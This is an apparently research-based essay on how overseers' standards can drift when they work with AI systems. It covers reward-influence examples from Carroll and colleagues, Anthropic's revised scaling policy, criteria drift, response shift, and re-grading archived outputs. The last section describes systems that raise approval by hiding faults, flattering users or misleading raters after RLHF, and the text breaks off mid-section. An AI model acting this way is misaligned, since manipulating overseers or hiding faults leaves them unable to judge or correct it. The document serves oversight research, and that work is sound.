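A problem is normatively ambiguous if no way of acting is best under every reward function the person could come to have. In that case the model doesn't settle which reward function should be used to score actions, so somebody has to choose.

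In the main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy content, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural state. His scores depend on his state at the time.

| Bob's state | System does nothing | System shows the content |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the developers score each step by the state Bob is in when it happens. Over H steps, doing nothing throughout earns 10H. Showing the content every time costs 100 at first, while Bob still objects, and earns 100 at each later step:

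−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100H − 200

Doing nothing scores 20 over two steps, 30 over three and 100 over ten. Showing the content scores 0, 100 and 800. So over any horizon longer than two steps, the best-scoring system shows the content, which turns Bob into someone he did not want to become.

Adding up the scores can show that Bob is better off only if both versions of him use the same scale, which is hard to establish. Another objection is that the natural Bob should object more strongly when the system has longer to influence him. Carroll and colleagues reply that the influenced Bob could then raise his own scores in response, and each would keep adjusting his scores to outweigh the other's.

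Another example in the paper is closer to the case of a lenient overseer. At first, a person gives a system 5 points for leaving them alone and 0 for influencing them. After being influenced, the same person gives 25 and 20. The person still prefers to be left alone, but each score is 20 points higher. Over three steps, a system that leaves the person alone earns 15, while one that influences them twice and then stops earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. If developers scored a system this way, it could gain by making its overseers more generous, even if the overseers didn't want that before or after the change.

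### Reward lock-in

Scoring every step by Bob's initial state, an obvious remedy, makes the system keep him judging as he did at the start. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. If Bob starts in his natural state, the system never shows him the content. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the scoring starts, the system always shows it, and would lead him back to those beliefs if he recovered. Asking Bob again every month would not necessarily help, because once locked in he may repeat his answer.

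A standard fixed in advance protects overseers only if it was sound when they recorded it. If an organisation first records the standard after its overseers have worked with the system for a year, it could make any damage to their judgment permanent.

Scoring by the initial state may not even preserve that state. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet, although it would not make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition urges him to write. He becomes a poet and hates it, but the assistant keeps urging him to write because only his earlier scores count.

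The scores don't show which state is the sound one. Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone on the couch when an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out. She doesn't want the nudge while she is tired, but once she has exercised she wishes the trainer would always nudge her. Her scores are exactly the same as Bob's. Many people would side with the natural Bob and the energetic Diana, which means trusting the earlier state in his case and the later one in hers. No rule that uses only the scores can give both answers. Likewise, an overseer's record of approvals can show that their standard has changed, but not whether the new one is better.

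### Eight notions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose scores count. The table shows what the best-scoring system would do under each if Bob starts in his natural state, Derek starts wanting to be a poet, and the system runs for at least three steps.

| Notion | Whose scores count | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each step | Influenced | Left alone |
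| Final reward | The person's at the end | Influenced | Influenced |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Left alone | Influenced |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had at each step without the system | Left alone | Influenced |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each step, but the system may not alter how the person changes | Left alone | Left alone |
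| Myopic reward | The person's now, for the next step only | Left alone | Influenced |
| Privileged reward | Those of one state that the developers choose | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | Those of every possible state, each with a veto | Left alone | Left alone |

Final reward is based on the idea that people judge best in hindsight. It gives a system the most freedom to influence people, because their earlier views don't count. Showing Bob the content once is enough to make him approve of having seen it.

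Natural shifts reward is meant to avoid lock-in. It uses how the person would have changed without the system as its standard. This rules out helping people to improve beyond what they would have managed alone. It also fails Derek, who would have gone on wanting to be a poet if nobody had encouraged him.

Under myopic reward, the system plans only one step ahead. This protects the natural Bob, because the first showing loses 100 points and the system ignores the later gains. But some influence earns reward immediately. A misleading headline gets a click now and loses the reader's trust later, so a myopic system would use it, while one that planned further ahead might not. It can also be hard to tell whether a system is myopic. A recommender may choose one video at a time, but if its developers keep retraining it to increase viewing time per session, it can end up behaving as if it had planned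 the whole session.

Privileged reward works if the developers choose the right state, but choosing that state is the problem they started with. Even the right choice can backfire, as it would for someone who decided that Derek's ambition was his true self.

Under the remaining two rules, the system leaves both men alone because it is allowed to do very little. Constrained real-time reward forbids any action that would change how a person's cognitive state develops. ParetoUD, short for Pareto efficiency and unambiguous desirability, allows influence only if the result scores at least as high as doing nothing by the standards of every cognitive state the person could reach. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one whose score can't be raised by one state's standards without being lowered by another's.

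For Bob and Diana, the only policy ParetoUD allows is doing nothing, but it sometimes permits action. Taylor, for example, is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which career is best, but both agree with the present Taylor that staying stuck is worst, so the system may encourage either career.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight rules either permit influence that people may not want or are too cautious to be useful. They use small invented examples, which show that each rule can fail but not how often it would. The examples also assume that the system knows every reward function a person could have. Carroll and colleagues think this strengthens their case, because the problem remains even with perfect information. They are still cautiously optimistic, since people manage, without a theory, to help friends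 whose wishes change.

The model also cannot directly represent what people want for their own future preferences. An overseer might be happy to change their mind because of new evidence but not because of flattering summaries, and could write that distinction into a directive.

### Later replies

Some researchers doubt that AI should be held to an earlier standard at all. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026), a survey, finds that several studies share the intuition that AI systems should respond to gradual changes in norms and expectations instead of staying tied to people's preferences at one point in time. This makes sense when people change their norms among themselves, but it is riskier when the AI being judged may have caused the change.

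*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that developers first need to know why people's moral judgments changed. Earlier judgments may be the better guide if people have stopped considering all the information in front of them. If people worked out what they think by making decisions, their later judgments are the better guide, and developers could give recent judgments more weight. If people are merely inconsistent, developers could use methods that tolerate noise.

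*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) proposes regulating how AI systems influence people's preferences over time, so that any changes are coherent, grounded in knowledge, protected from manipulation, and acceptable to the person on reflection. The last condition could be met even in a case like Bob's, because a contented conspiracy theorist might well endorse how he had changed.

Their division of preferences into layers may be more useful for directives. The layers run from short-term wants, through practical goals and long-term commitments, up to abstract values. Overseers could bind themselves on the upper layers and leave the lower ones open. In the earlier example, the online pharmacy's overseers could commit never to let customers pay twice for one order, but remain free to change how they test for double payments.

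### Criteria written before the verdict

Some people who evaluate AI systems already set part of their standard in advance. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Dietz, 2026) presents a tool for judging long answers to complex questions. An expert lists the pieces of information that matter, called nuggets, and marks each as something an answer must contain, should contain or should avoid. For a question about avocados, the expert might note that the fruit's popularity has led to a rise in crime in Mexico. An AI model turns the note into a question and checks which answers address it. The model is allowed to tidy the expert's wording but not to add criteria.

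This order is meant to prevent anchoring, because the expert decides what matters before the model suggests anything. It also gives more support than asking people to score whole answers alone, which is tiring and lets their criteria drift. An organisation that is worried about its overseers can also compare this year's written list with last year's.

But the experts read the systems' answers as they write their lists, because Dietz argues that people can recognise a good answer but struggle to list everything it needs. They see the answers in random order and without the systems' names, which prevents favouritism. These precautions would not help if every system left out the same thing and the experts came to regard the omission as normal.

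At the end, the experts check whether the ranking of systems agrees with their own impression, and can change the weights if it doesn't. This helps catch badly worded nuggets, but if the experts' standards have shifted, the new weights could reflect that shift. Dietz describes a prototype and does not test whether people judge better with it.

An organisation could keep two lists of standards, one written before the overseers have seen any outputs and one written after they have read a sample. The second will probably be more complete, but if it leaves out a standard from the first, the organisation can ask why.

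Overseers can also record their own verdict on a case before they see the AI system's, as Mitchell and colleagues propose. This works like an advance directive, but only for a few minutes. It protects a single verdict from the AI's suggestion, but if the overseer's standard has slipped over the past year, that verdict will reflect the lower standard. Criteria written before the overseer began using the system could reveal the slip, provided someone keeps them and applies them as written.

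### A developer's promise to pause

AI developers have made advance commitments with much higher stakes. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The policy set levels of capability, such as the ability to help people create dangerous weapons, and called for stricter safeguards at each level. The company would pause if it could not put the safeguards in place in time. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks.

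In February 2026 the company dropped its commitment to pause. Anthropic (2026) gives three main reasons:

- The thresholds were more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. By the time slower laboratory studies were finished, more powerful models were available.
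- Governments had acted slowly, and policy had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth.
- One company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. A report by the research organisation RAND called the highest level of security against theft of a model "currently not possible".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development. The new version separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It keeps the existing safeguards and adds regular risk reports and nonbinding public goals. Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead and lacks a strong argument that the risk is contained, or if its competitors have such an argument and its own safeguards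 are weaker than theirs.

The three reasons can be good reasons to change a policy, but none of them is that the models turned out to be safer than expected. The company could have foreseen some of them in 2023, when it was deciding what to promise.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complains that people relied on Anthropic's promise to pause, and that breaking it makes later promises harder to believe. Mowshowitz does not argue that Anthropic should pause merely because it once said it would. He quotes Oliver Habryka, a critic of the company, who recalls employees saying on more than a dozen occasions that the policy "binds them to a mast". Semafor reports in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that a board member used the same image, from the story of Ulysses, to explain why the company preferred a more flexible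 approach.

The company's promise was always less binding than it looked. Williams and Freund point out that the first version let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", and the second let it lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent ones. In their view, the company could either keep the promise and fall behind, keep it on paper and use the escape clause, or drop it openly. They prefer the third option, partly because using the escape clause would have given the company a reason to understate how much risk its own models added.

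They still see a loss, because a pause would have been a credible warning, and a report in which a company calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies releasing the model anyway would not get the same reaction. Other companies might also weaken their promises without publishing more about their risks in return.

### Who may amend a commitment

People who agree that the policy needed to change can still object to who was allowed to change it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, propose amendments. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body. The officer also interprets the policy. An outside reviewer checks compliance with only the main procedures, about once a year.

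Smaller amendments raise the same problem. A history of the policy by Anthropic (2026) records that the company once finished a round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. The next version of the policy, in October 2024, allowed six months, because the company thought a longer interval would prevent rushed tests. In May 2025, the company changed its security standard to exclude more kinds of insider threat, and in the same month it activated the safeguards that included that standard. Both changes may have been sensible, but the company relaxed the first requirement after missing it and the second as it was taking effect.

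By May 2026 the policy had gone through eight versions. Since April 2026 it has allowed the Trust, which is outside management, to request an outside review of a risk report, and has required the company to get the Trust's approval for the choice of reviewers. This change did not give the Trust a veto over amendments to the policy.

None of this shows that Anthropic's leaders judge risk worse than they did in 2023. But if their judgment had worsened, they would still be the ones proposing the amendments and interpreting the rules.

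### What a directive for overseers should specify

Suppose the pharmacy's overseers write a directive before they start working with the coding agent. They need to settle five things.

First, the directive should cover faults that the overseers expect to reject whatever else they learn, such as charging a customer twice, and leave out matters of taste. A narrow directive does less damage if it turns out to be wrong. If a rule depends on what other companies do, the overseers should say so at the start, as thezvi says Anthropic should have done more clearly.

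The directive also needs a trigger that other people can observe without asking the overseers how they are doing. For example, it could take effect when an overseer misses five of 20 seeded errors or approves an output that the written criteria reject. It should also cover cases where the evidence is unclear, as it was with Anthropic's biology tests. A second reviewer could then check the overseer's approvals until another test gives a clear result.

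The response to a failed test has to be undemanding enough that people will carry it out. If one failed test stopped every release, managers would have a strong reason to explain the failure away. Williams and Freund describe a similar problem with Anthropic's old policy, which gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold. Someone who has nothing to lose from the response should therefore decide whether the condition that triggers it has been met.

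Someone also has to interpret the directive. "Never charge a customer twice" clearly covers a retry after a successful payment, but perhaps not a temporary hold on a card that the bank releases the next day. The interpreter should be someone who has had little exposure to the agent and has no release deadline to meet. It would help if the interpreter asked the overseers about such cases while they were writing the directive, and kept their answers.

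The directive needs an amendment procedure that does not depend on the overseers whose judgment is in doubt. They should be able to propose changes, since they know most about how the agent fails, but they should not have the final say.

ParetoUD suggests a way to sort proposed changes to the rules. A change can take effect at once if it is better than the existing rule by both the earlier standard and the current overseers' judgment. A new check for an unanticipated timing error would probably qualify. If only the current overseers favour a change, people who have not used the agent should decide. This would apply if the overseers wanted to drop the check for double charges because the agent rarely fails it. The interpreter can work out what the earlier standard implies from the written criteria and the overseers' first verdicts.

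This would be less rigid than ParetoUD, because a disputed change could still go ahead once someone else had examined it. The old rule would apply in the meantime, which makes sense only if the overseers wrote it before working with the agent and waiting does little harm. In an emergency, the interpreter could suspend a rule for two days, after which it would apply again unless the outside group agreed to drop it.

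The same procedure has to cover changes to the procedure itself. Otherwise the overseers could begin by voting themselves the final say.

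## Telling a degraded standard from an improved one

When overseers ask an outside group to let them drop one of their own rules, the request will sound much the same whether they have learned something or grown careless. The group can't keep the older rule by default, because people seldom know everything they want from an AI system until they have seen what it produces.

### Criteria that change during grading

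For *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues gave nine people who work with language models a tool for grading outputs. The outputs came from an AI model that had picked well-known names out of 100 tweets and described each in a sentence. Participants marked outputs as good or bad and chose criteria for software to apply to the rest. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," one participant said. Participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they worked out many of those criteria by grading, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift.

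Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria to fit the model's behaviour. Two of them began by failing any output that listed something other than a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that *most* of the items be proper nouns. Perhaps their first rule was too strict for the task, or perhaps they lowered it to match what the model could do. Nobody had more than 40 minutes with the tool, so the change happened within that time.

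Later work mostly accepts criteria drift and designs around it. *RubricCraft* (2026) repeats the point that some criteria exist only relative to the outputs a person has seen. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) presents a tool that helps people derive scoring rules from examples instead of asking them to state the rules first. This is convenient, but a tool that learns from people's current scores will also learn from any decline in their standard.

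Grading more outputs doesn't reliably make people better graders. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) followed people who evaluated a chatbot's answers over several rounds. In the first two rounds, they became more familiar with the criteria but not necessarily more accurate. Some confused correctness with depth, and in one round they found answers with several references more credible. An overseer whose judgment had changed in this way might well describe the change as having gained experience.

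### Response shift

Medical researchers met a similar problem in quality-of-life questionnaires. Some patients with a life-threatening disease report that their quality of life is stable or even improving, which is puzzling if "good" still means what it meant before they fell ill. Sprangers and Schwartz (1999), in *Integrating response shift into health-related quality of life research*, proposed that people adapt to illness partly by changing the standards, values and concepts behind their answers. They called this response shift, a term education researchers had coined 20 years earlier. It has three forms. The patient examples below come from Vanier, Oort and colleagues (2021), *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes*.

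- Recalibration is a change in a person's internal scale. A man rates his back pain at 5 out of 10, where 10 is the worst pain imaginable. Then he has an attack of renal colic, which is far worse than anything he had imagined, and rates the same back pain at 3.
- Reprioritisation is a change in how much each part of the thing matters. After a car crash leaves someone with permanent difficulty moving, friendships may count for more in their quality of life and physical ability for less.
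- Reconceptualisation is a change in what the thing is. Someone who has been through a depression may come to regard exhaustion as part of mental health, having always thought of it as physical.

All three could happen to an overseer. One who has seen an AI agent delete a customer database may start to call a broken button "minor" when they would once have called it "serious". Another may come to value speed over exactness. A third may at first call code correct if it does what customers need, but later call it correct if it passes its tests.

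*Abandoning the language of "response shift"* (Ubel, Peeters and Smith, 2010) objects that the term lumps measurement errors together with real changes in people's lives. The man with back pain hurts as much as before and has only changed the number he reports, whereas someone who has adapted to an illness may really be living better. Likewise, if an overseer now calls the broken button "minor" but still refuses to release it, only the wording has changed. An organisation that wants to track its overseers' standards should therefore record what they accept and reject, and rely less on their severity ratings.

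Response shift also seems to be smaller than its reputation suggests. Sawatzky, Sajobi and colleagues (2023), in *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures*, reviewed 150 studies, and 87% of them detected it. But those studies tested 4,868 possible effects, and only 16% of the tests were positive. With an average of 32 tests per study and a 5% chance of a false alarm on each, about four studies in five would detect at least one effect even if none existed. This calculation assumes the tests were independent, which they surely weren't. A rate of 16% is still about three times what chance would produce. Recalibration effects were typically small, at 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations.

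### The then-test

Howard and colleagues devised the best-known test for recalibration in 1979, after a programme meant to make people less dogmatic appeared to do the opposite. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic afterwards, yet told interviewers that the programme had helped. Howard and colleagues suspected that it had changed participants' standard for what counts as dogmatic. They therefore introduced the then-test, which asks people at the end to rate their earlier selves again.

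Suppose a patient rates her health 60 out of 100 both before and after treatment, but now says her earlier health deserved a 45.

recorded change = rating after − rating before = 60 − 60 = 0

change by her present standard = rating after − then-test = 60 − 45 = 15

shift in her standard = rating before − then-test = 60 − 45 = 15

On this reading she gained 15 points, and the questionnaire missed the gain because she had also become 15 points harder to satisfy. (The last two figures match only because her two recorded ratings did.)

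But she may have misremembered how she felt. McPhail and Haines (2010), in *Response shift, recall bias and their effect on measuring change*, checked this with 101 older patients at a hospital in Brisbane, who stayed for a median of 38 days. At discharge, patients rated their health, took the then-test, and finally tried to recall the number they had given on admission.

| Rating, from 0 to 100 | Average |
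|---|---|
| Health on admission, rated at the time | 63.2 |
| Health at discharge | 72.5 |
| Health on admission, rated again at discharge (then-test) | 45.7 |
| Number they thought they had given on admission | 47.5 |

The then-test suggests a shift of 17.5 points. But patients remembered their original answer as 15.7 points lower than it was, which leaves less than 2 points for any change of standard.

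That correction may subtract real response shift along with the recall error. Patients answered the recall question straight after the then-test, and their two averages were almost the same, so some may have worked out their old answer from the new one. *Conventional and retrospective change in health-related quality of life of trauma patients* also found that the two measures largely overlapped, with an agreement of 0.68, where 1 would be perfect. Sébille, Lix and colleagues (2021), in *Critical examination of current response shift methods*, add that people who expect a treatment to work may infer that they must have been worse before it.

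The then-test also assumes that patients use the same standard for both ratings they give at the end. For *Using a retrospective pretest instead of a conventional pretest is replacing biases* (2015), Taminiau-Bloem, Schwartz and colleagues had 24 people with cancer think aloud as they answered questions about their quality of life, before and after radiotherapy. One woman rated her present quality of life at 3, comparing it with her life before cancer. A few minutes later she rated the week before treatment at 7, comparing it with how she felt now. Because she used a different standard for each rating, it makes little sense to subtract one from the other. Across all the patients, the standard differed more often between the two final ratings than between the ratings before and after treatment. Patients thought of the right period and described it as they had at the time in only 60 of 162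 then-test answers.

### Anchoring vignettes

Another way to detect a shift, without relying on memory, is to have people judge something that can't have changed. An anchoring vignette is a short description of an imaginary patient, which real patients rate on the scale they use for themselves. If they rate the same description differently six months later, the difference must come from the raters.

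The method requires patients to judge the imaginary person by the same standard they apply to themselves, which researchers call response consistency. Comparisons between people also require everyone to understand the description in the same way, which is called vignette equivalence. "Severe pain" would mean different things to different patients, so a good vignette specifies how many days the pain lasted and what it kept the person from doing.

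Topp, Heesen and colleagues (2020) got a discouraging result despite considerable care in *Challenges and lessons learned from using anchoring vignettes*. They had 100 people with multiple sclerosis or psoriasis rate 16 vignettes, and 93 of them rated the same vignettes again three to six months later. For most vignettes the group's average hardly changed, but individual patients' ratings did. Agreement between a person's first and second ratings was at most 0.55, and for nine vignettes it was below 0.40. Some patients' ratings rose by 50 points on a 100-point scale, and others fell by as much. *Testing the construct validity of a health transition question* found only small changes when patients rated vignettes twice, so the method isn't hopeless. But a change in one person's judgment of one item is very weak evidence that their standard has changed.

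### When faults become rare

People's standards can also shift because of what else they have seen. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed students 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. For some students, the share of dots from the blue half of that range fell from 50% to 6%, and they began to call dots blue that they had earlier called "not blue". Students for whom the share stayed constant didn't change how they judged the dots.

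The effect appeared even when the researchers told students that blue dots would become less common, and even when they asked students to be consistent and offered $10 to the five most consistent. It reversed when blue dots became more common. The effect also appeared in an experiment on ethical judgment, in which 84 students acted as a review board for proposed research. Once clearly unethical proposals became rare, students rejected more of the ambiguous ones, such as giving people a plant as a remedy for itching when it actually causes itching.

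Levari and colleagues take no position on whether such expansion is good or bad, which would depend on the concept. A shopper may sensibly accept speckled bananas as ripe when there are no yellow ones, but a radiologist shouldn't start counting more things as tumours because tumours have become rarer.

As an AI system improves and its faults become rarer, overseers might grow stricter and reject sound work, or they might miss more of the remaining faults, as airport screeners and others who search for rare targets usually do. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, found that feedback can explain the difference. They repeated the dot experiment online with 51 people and told them in one half of the session whether each answer was right. As blue dots became rare, people called more of the ambiguous dots blue without feedback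 and fewer with it. Their criterion moved in opposite directions, while their sensitivity barely changed.

Lyu and colleagues think that people with feedback notice that most of their mistakes are now false alarms, and so raise fewer alarms. Overseers probably get a lopsided version of this feedback, because programmers complain quickly when a reviewer blocks good code, while a missed fault may not surface for months. If so, overseers of an improving system would become more lenient without the system having persuaded them of anything.

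Test items can add to the problem. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) points out that these items, whose answers are already known, make faults seem more or less common to labellers, even if the real work stays the same. It also warns that labellers who see a similar share of faults can come to make similar errors.

### Re-grading archived outputs

An organisation can combine these methods to test its overseers. It keeps a sample of outputs that the overseers graded before they started using the AI system, along with their verdicts. A year later it mixes these outputs with new ones and has the same overseers grade them all, without saying which are old.

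This amounts to a then-test without the memory problem, because an overseer can read last year's code, while a patient has to remember last year's pain. The archived output also works as a vignette, and response consistency is less of a worry because judging outputs is already the overseer's job.

Content moderators do something similar. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a system that keeps each version of its policies and periodically relabels older content so that figures from different periods can be compared. Where possible, the system also keeps using the same version of the AI model that does the labelling. *Who Drifted* (2026) addresses how to tell whether a change in an AI judge's scores comes from the judge or from the system it scores. It creates drift deliberately by giving the same model a stricter scoring prompt.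 An organisation can rerun last year's AI judge, but it can't have its human overseers judge as they did last year, so it has to keep their verdicts from that time.

Overseers mustn't recognise the old items, because they might grade them to be consistent with their earlier grades and so hide the shift that the test is meant to detect. One participant in Shankar and colleagues' study twice gave a bad grade only for consistency with earlier grades.

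Suppose a team of overseers grades 200 outputs in January, before using the system, and grades them again the following January. A comparison team does the same but never uses the system.

| Team | Rejected at first | Rejected a year later | Changed from reject to accept | Changed from accept to reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed | 60 | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| Unexposed | 58 | 55 | 20 | 17 |

Both teams changed their minds often, as Topp and colleagues' patients did. In the unexposed team the changes nearly cancel out, so they look like ordinary inconsistency. In the exposed team, 30 of 40 changes went towards acceptance. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this lopsided would happen about twice in 1,000 tests. The share that exposure might explain is

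(40 − 60) − (55 − 58) = −20 + 3 = −17

so the exposed team now rejects 17 fewer of the 200 outputs than its own past and the other team's year would suggest.

The figure depends on how the organisation picked the 200 outputs. If it had archived only rejected outputs, verdicts could change only from rejection to acceptance, and ordinary inconsistency would look like leniency. The comparison team's daily work should also contain about as many faults as the exposed team's. Otherwise the rarity of faults, rather than AI, could explain the gap.

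McPhail and Haines's recall question can also show whether overseers have noticed a change in their own standard. After the grading, a colleague can reveal which outputs were old and ask the overseers what verdicts they gave the first time. An overseer who now accepts an output they once rejected, and is sure they would always have accepted it, has not noticed the change. If they instead say "I used to reject these," they have noticed it and can at least be asked why.

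### Stopping exposure

Doctors often test a suspected cause by removing it. If an older patient becomes confused after starting a new drug, the doctor may stop the drug and reassess the patient once it has left the body. Recovery suggests that the drug caused the confusion, though the patient might have recovered anyway.

The organisation could likewise have half of the exposed team, chosen at random, work without the system for three months. Everyone would then grade another 200 archived outputs, of which the team had originally rejected 60. If those who stopped using the system now reject 57 and those who carried on still reject 40, continued exposure was probably keeping the standard low. Random choice matters because people who volunteer for a break may already have distrusted the system.

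If both halves still reject about 40, the result is much harder to interpret. The team may have learned something lasting, exposure may have done lasting harm, or the break may have been too short. In Lyu and colleagues' experiment, people who started with feedback adopted a criterion and kept it in the later part without feedback. *How one block of trials influences the next* reports persistent effects of this kind in decisions about images of skin lesions.

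Even a clear result shows only that exposure changed the standard, not that the old standard was better. The team could have learned from exposure that some of its January rejections were needless, and if it went back to rejecting 57, it might just have forgotten this.

Examining the 30 outputs that the team stopped rejecting would help. Where an output has a known answer, measuring sensitivity and criterion can separate lost skill from leniency. Where it doesn't, later events sometimes show whether the new standard is better. Suppose that many of the 30 lacked a second check before issuing a refund, and that hundreds of similar changes have since gone live without a single wrong refund. In that case, the January rule was probably unnecessary. But if the team has come to accept a few more errors in return for a faster site, later events can only show how many errors there were and how much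 faster the site became. Whether the added speed justifies the errors is normatively ambiguous in Carroll and colleagues' sense, because the old and new standards define "better" differently.

### Marks of a legitimate change

If the direction of a change in the overseers' standard doesn't show whether it was an improvement, its history might. A change looks more legitimate if the overseers have relevant reasons for it, if their earlier selves would have endorsed it, and if it lasts when they are away from the system. These signs are worth checking, though any of them can mislead.

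Overseers' standard can get worse even when they have a relevant reason for the change and believe it. The pharmacy's overseers want to stop checking refunds by hand because the agent has only one recorded error in its past 1,000 refunds. That record bears directly on whether the check is worth the time, but it counts only errors that somebody caught, and the overseers have been checking less and less carefully.

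People can also find good reasons for a change that something else caused. Vanier and colleagues list adaptive preferences, which people unconsciously alter to suit the options they have, among the possible causes of response shift. An overseer whose agent never explains its work properly may come to prefer short explanations, and short explanations do have advantages. Asking whether the overseer would still prefer them if the agent started to write good long ones would reveal more than asking for reasons. A change can also be an improvement even if the overseer can't give a reason for it. Experienced reviewers sometimes begin to distrust a certain kind of code before they can say what is wrong with it, and turn out to be right.

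Asking whether an overseer's earlier self would endorse a change in their standard fails as a test when the earlier self was mistaken. Someone overseeing a medical chatbot might at first reject any answer that mentions a drug's rare side effects, for fear of scaring patients off their medicine. After meeting patients who were harmed because nobody had warned them, they might start requiring the warnings. Their earlier self would have rejected this improvement. We could ask what the earlier self would have thought after meeting the same patients, but then someone has to choose what the earlier self learns, and a sufficiently one-sided choice could win approval for almost anything. The test can also approve a bad change. Someone who was already impatient with safety checks when they joined the team would have endorsed later skipping most of them.

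Asking a *recent* self is even riskier. A standard can fall a little each month, always by an amount last month's overseer would accept, until it reaches a level the overseer of two years ago would have found shocking.

Persistence away from the system would count a lasting false belief as legitimate and a useful but forgotten lesson as illegitimate, even though it seems the most objective of the three marks because the organisation can measure it. Some of the chatbot users whom Sharma and colleagues studied adopted elaborate conspiracy theories and showed no sign of regretting it, and nothing suggests that closing the app would have changed their minds. By contrast, an overseer who learned from the agent's explanations how to spot timing errors might lose that skill after three months of other work.

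The outside group could reasonably refuse a change that fails on all three counts, at least until someone makes a better case for it. When the marks conflict, the group has to examine the standard itself instead of asking about the overseers. For the refund check, someone should review a few hundred refunds in full, without the agent's help, and count the errors that the overseers' figure left out.

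## AI systems trained on their overseers' approval

Developers may train the next version of an AI system on its overseers' verdicts, so oversight can change the system. A neurologist's questions, by contrast, may teach stroke patients which answers the examiner expects, but they do not change the damage in the brain. An approval signal is a human rating, choice or acceptance that developers use to train or select a system. It contains the overseers' mistakes as well as their good judgments, so a system can raise its score by producing things they wrongly approve.

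In a few cases, medical tests have favored what they fail to detect. The most widely used rapid tests for malaria detect a protein that some strains of the parasite no longer make. Where doctors treat only patients who test positive, those strains have an advantage, although no parasite is trying to evade the test. But strokes and dementia, which can cause anosognosia, don't spread from patient to patient, so tests for anosognosia have never favored the forms they miss.

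### How careless approvals could train a system

Mitchell and colleagues describe how impaired oversight could reinforce itself. An alert overseer who reads an AI agent's plan closely may refuse it, but one who is tired or has lost touch with the work may approve it quickly because the explanation reads well. If developers count hasty approvals as successes along with careful ones, training favours confident summaries, fewer interruptions and plans that are easy to skim. These make it harder for overseers to stay alert, so the next round of approvals is worse. This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever approval stops tracking what it is supposed to measure.

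The signal detection figures from the first section show what such a system would learn. Suppose it earns 1 for each approved output and 0 for each rejected one. The overseer rejects a share H of faulty outputs and a share F of sound ones, so the average gain from getting an output right is

(1 − F) − (1 − H) = H − F

The AI's incentive to be right is 0.84 − 0.16 = 0.68 with the overseer at the start, 0.62 with the lenient overseer, and 0.38 with the overseer who has lost skill. Leniency therefore weakens the incentive only slightly, while lost skill nearly halves it.

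But the system could gain just as much by hiding a fault as by repairing it. If the overseer can't tell the faulty output from a sound one, the overseer approves it with probability 1 − F, and the gain is again H − F. When approval is the only reward, training will therefore tend to produce whichever behavior is easier to learn. Hiding a fault is easier when the overseer is less skilled.

Mitchell and colleagues call the loop "potential" and offer no data of their own on it. The evidence for its steps is uneven. Studies have partly measured whether working with AI weakens people's checking, though mostly in people with little training. Weaker overseers let more faults through, but they don't necessarily approve more work overall, since the less skilled overseer in the example also rejected a lot of good work. Developers certainly train systems on human feedback, although Mitchell and colleagues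 note that developers are partly replacing it with feedback from AI models.

The claim that AI systems trained on their overseers' approval then impair those overseers' judgment is mostly conjecture. The closest evidence is about personal advice. *Dead Cognitions* (Tuor, 2026) reports that Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Users who received these endorsements became less willing to take responsibility for what they had done. Mitchell and colleagues add that users preferred and trusted the more agreeable models. None of this research measured how well people check an AI system's work.

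In an essay written with Claude, Tuor suggests another way that training on approval could impair overseers' judgment. A chatbot may do most of the thinking and then credit the user with the insight, and raters may reward this because they are fooled too. If so, training would make people steadily worse at judging their own contribution. Tuor argues for this without data.

### Raters before and after training

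*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how training a system on people's approval makes its errors harder to catch. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's ratings of outputs, train a second model to predict those ratings, and then train the system to produce outputs that the second model rates highly.

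In one task, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, including teachers, writers and editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and ten students who knew the programming language had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. The students could run the program and write their own tests. Raters earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an output came from before or after the training.

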